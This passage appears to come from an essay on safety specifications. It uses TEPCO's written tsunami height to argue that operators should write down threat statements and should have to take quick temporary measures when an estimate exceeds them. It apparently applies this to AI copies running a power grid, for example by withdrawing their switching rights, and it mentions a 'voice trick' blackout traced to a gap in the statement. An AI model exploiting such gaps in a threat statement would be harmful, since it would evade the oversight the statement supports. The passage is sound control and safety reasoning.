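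Without a specification, however, nobody can say what a system was protected against. Investigators could tell that TEPCO had underestimated the tsunami because TEPCO had written down a height. They could compare that height with the later estimates and show that the company and the regulator had failed to act on a known gap. If TEPCO had promised only that the plant was "safe against tsunamis", it could have argued that nobody could have foreseen such a wave.

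The written figure made the gap visible but didn't get anyone to close it. So the complacency objection is a good reason to attach a duty to the figure. If a credible estimate exceeds a clause in the threat statement, the operator should have to take a temporary measure within days, without waiting for experts to agree on the estimate. For the grid operator, this could be as simple as withdrawing the copies' switching rights until the review is over. TEPCO had no measure that simple, although it could have moved some generators to higher ground or made the battery rooms watertight.

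A written statement would also help after a blackout. Investigators who traced the voice trick to the missing entry on skills could warn every other operator using the same statement, and that same day those operators could change how they confirm an emergency. Operators who had never written down their assumptions would first have to check whether they had made the same mistake.
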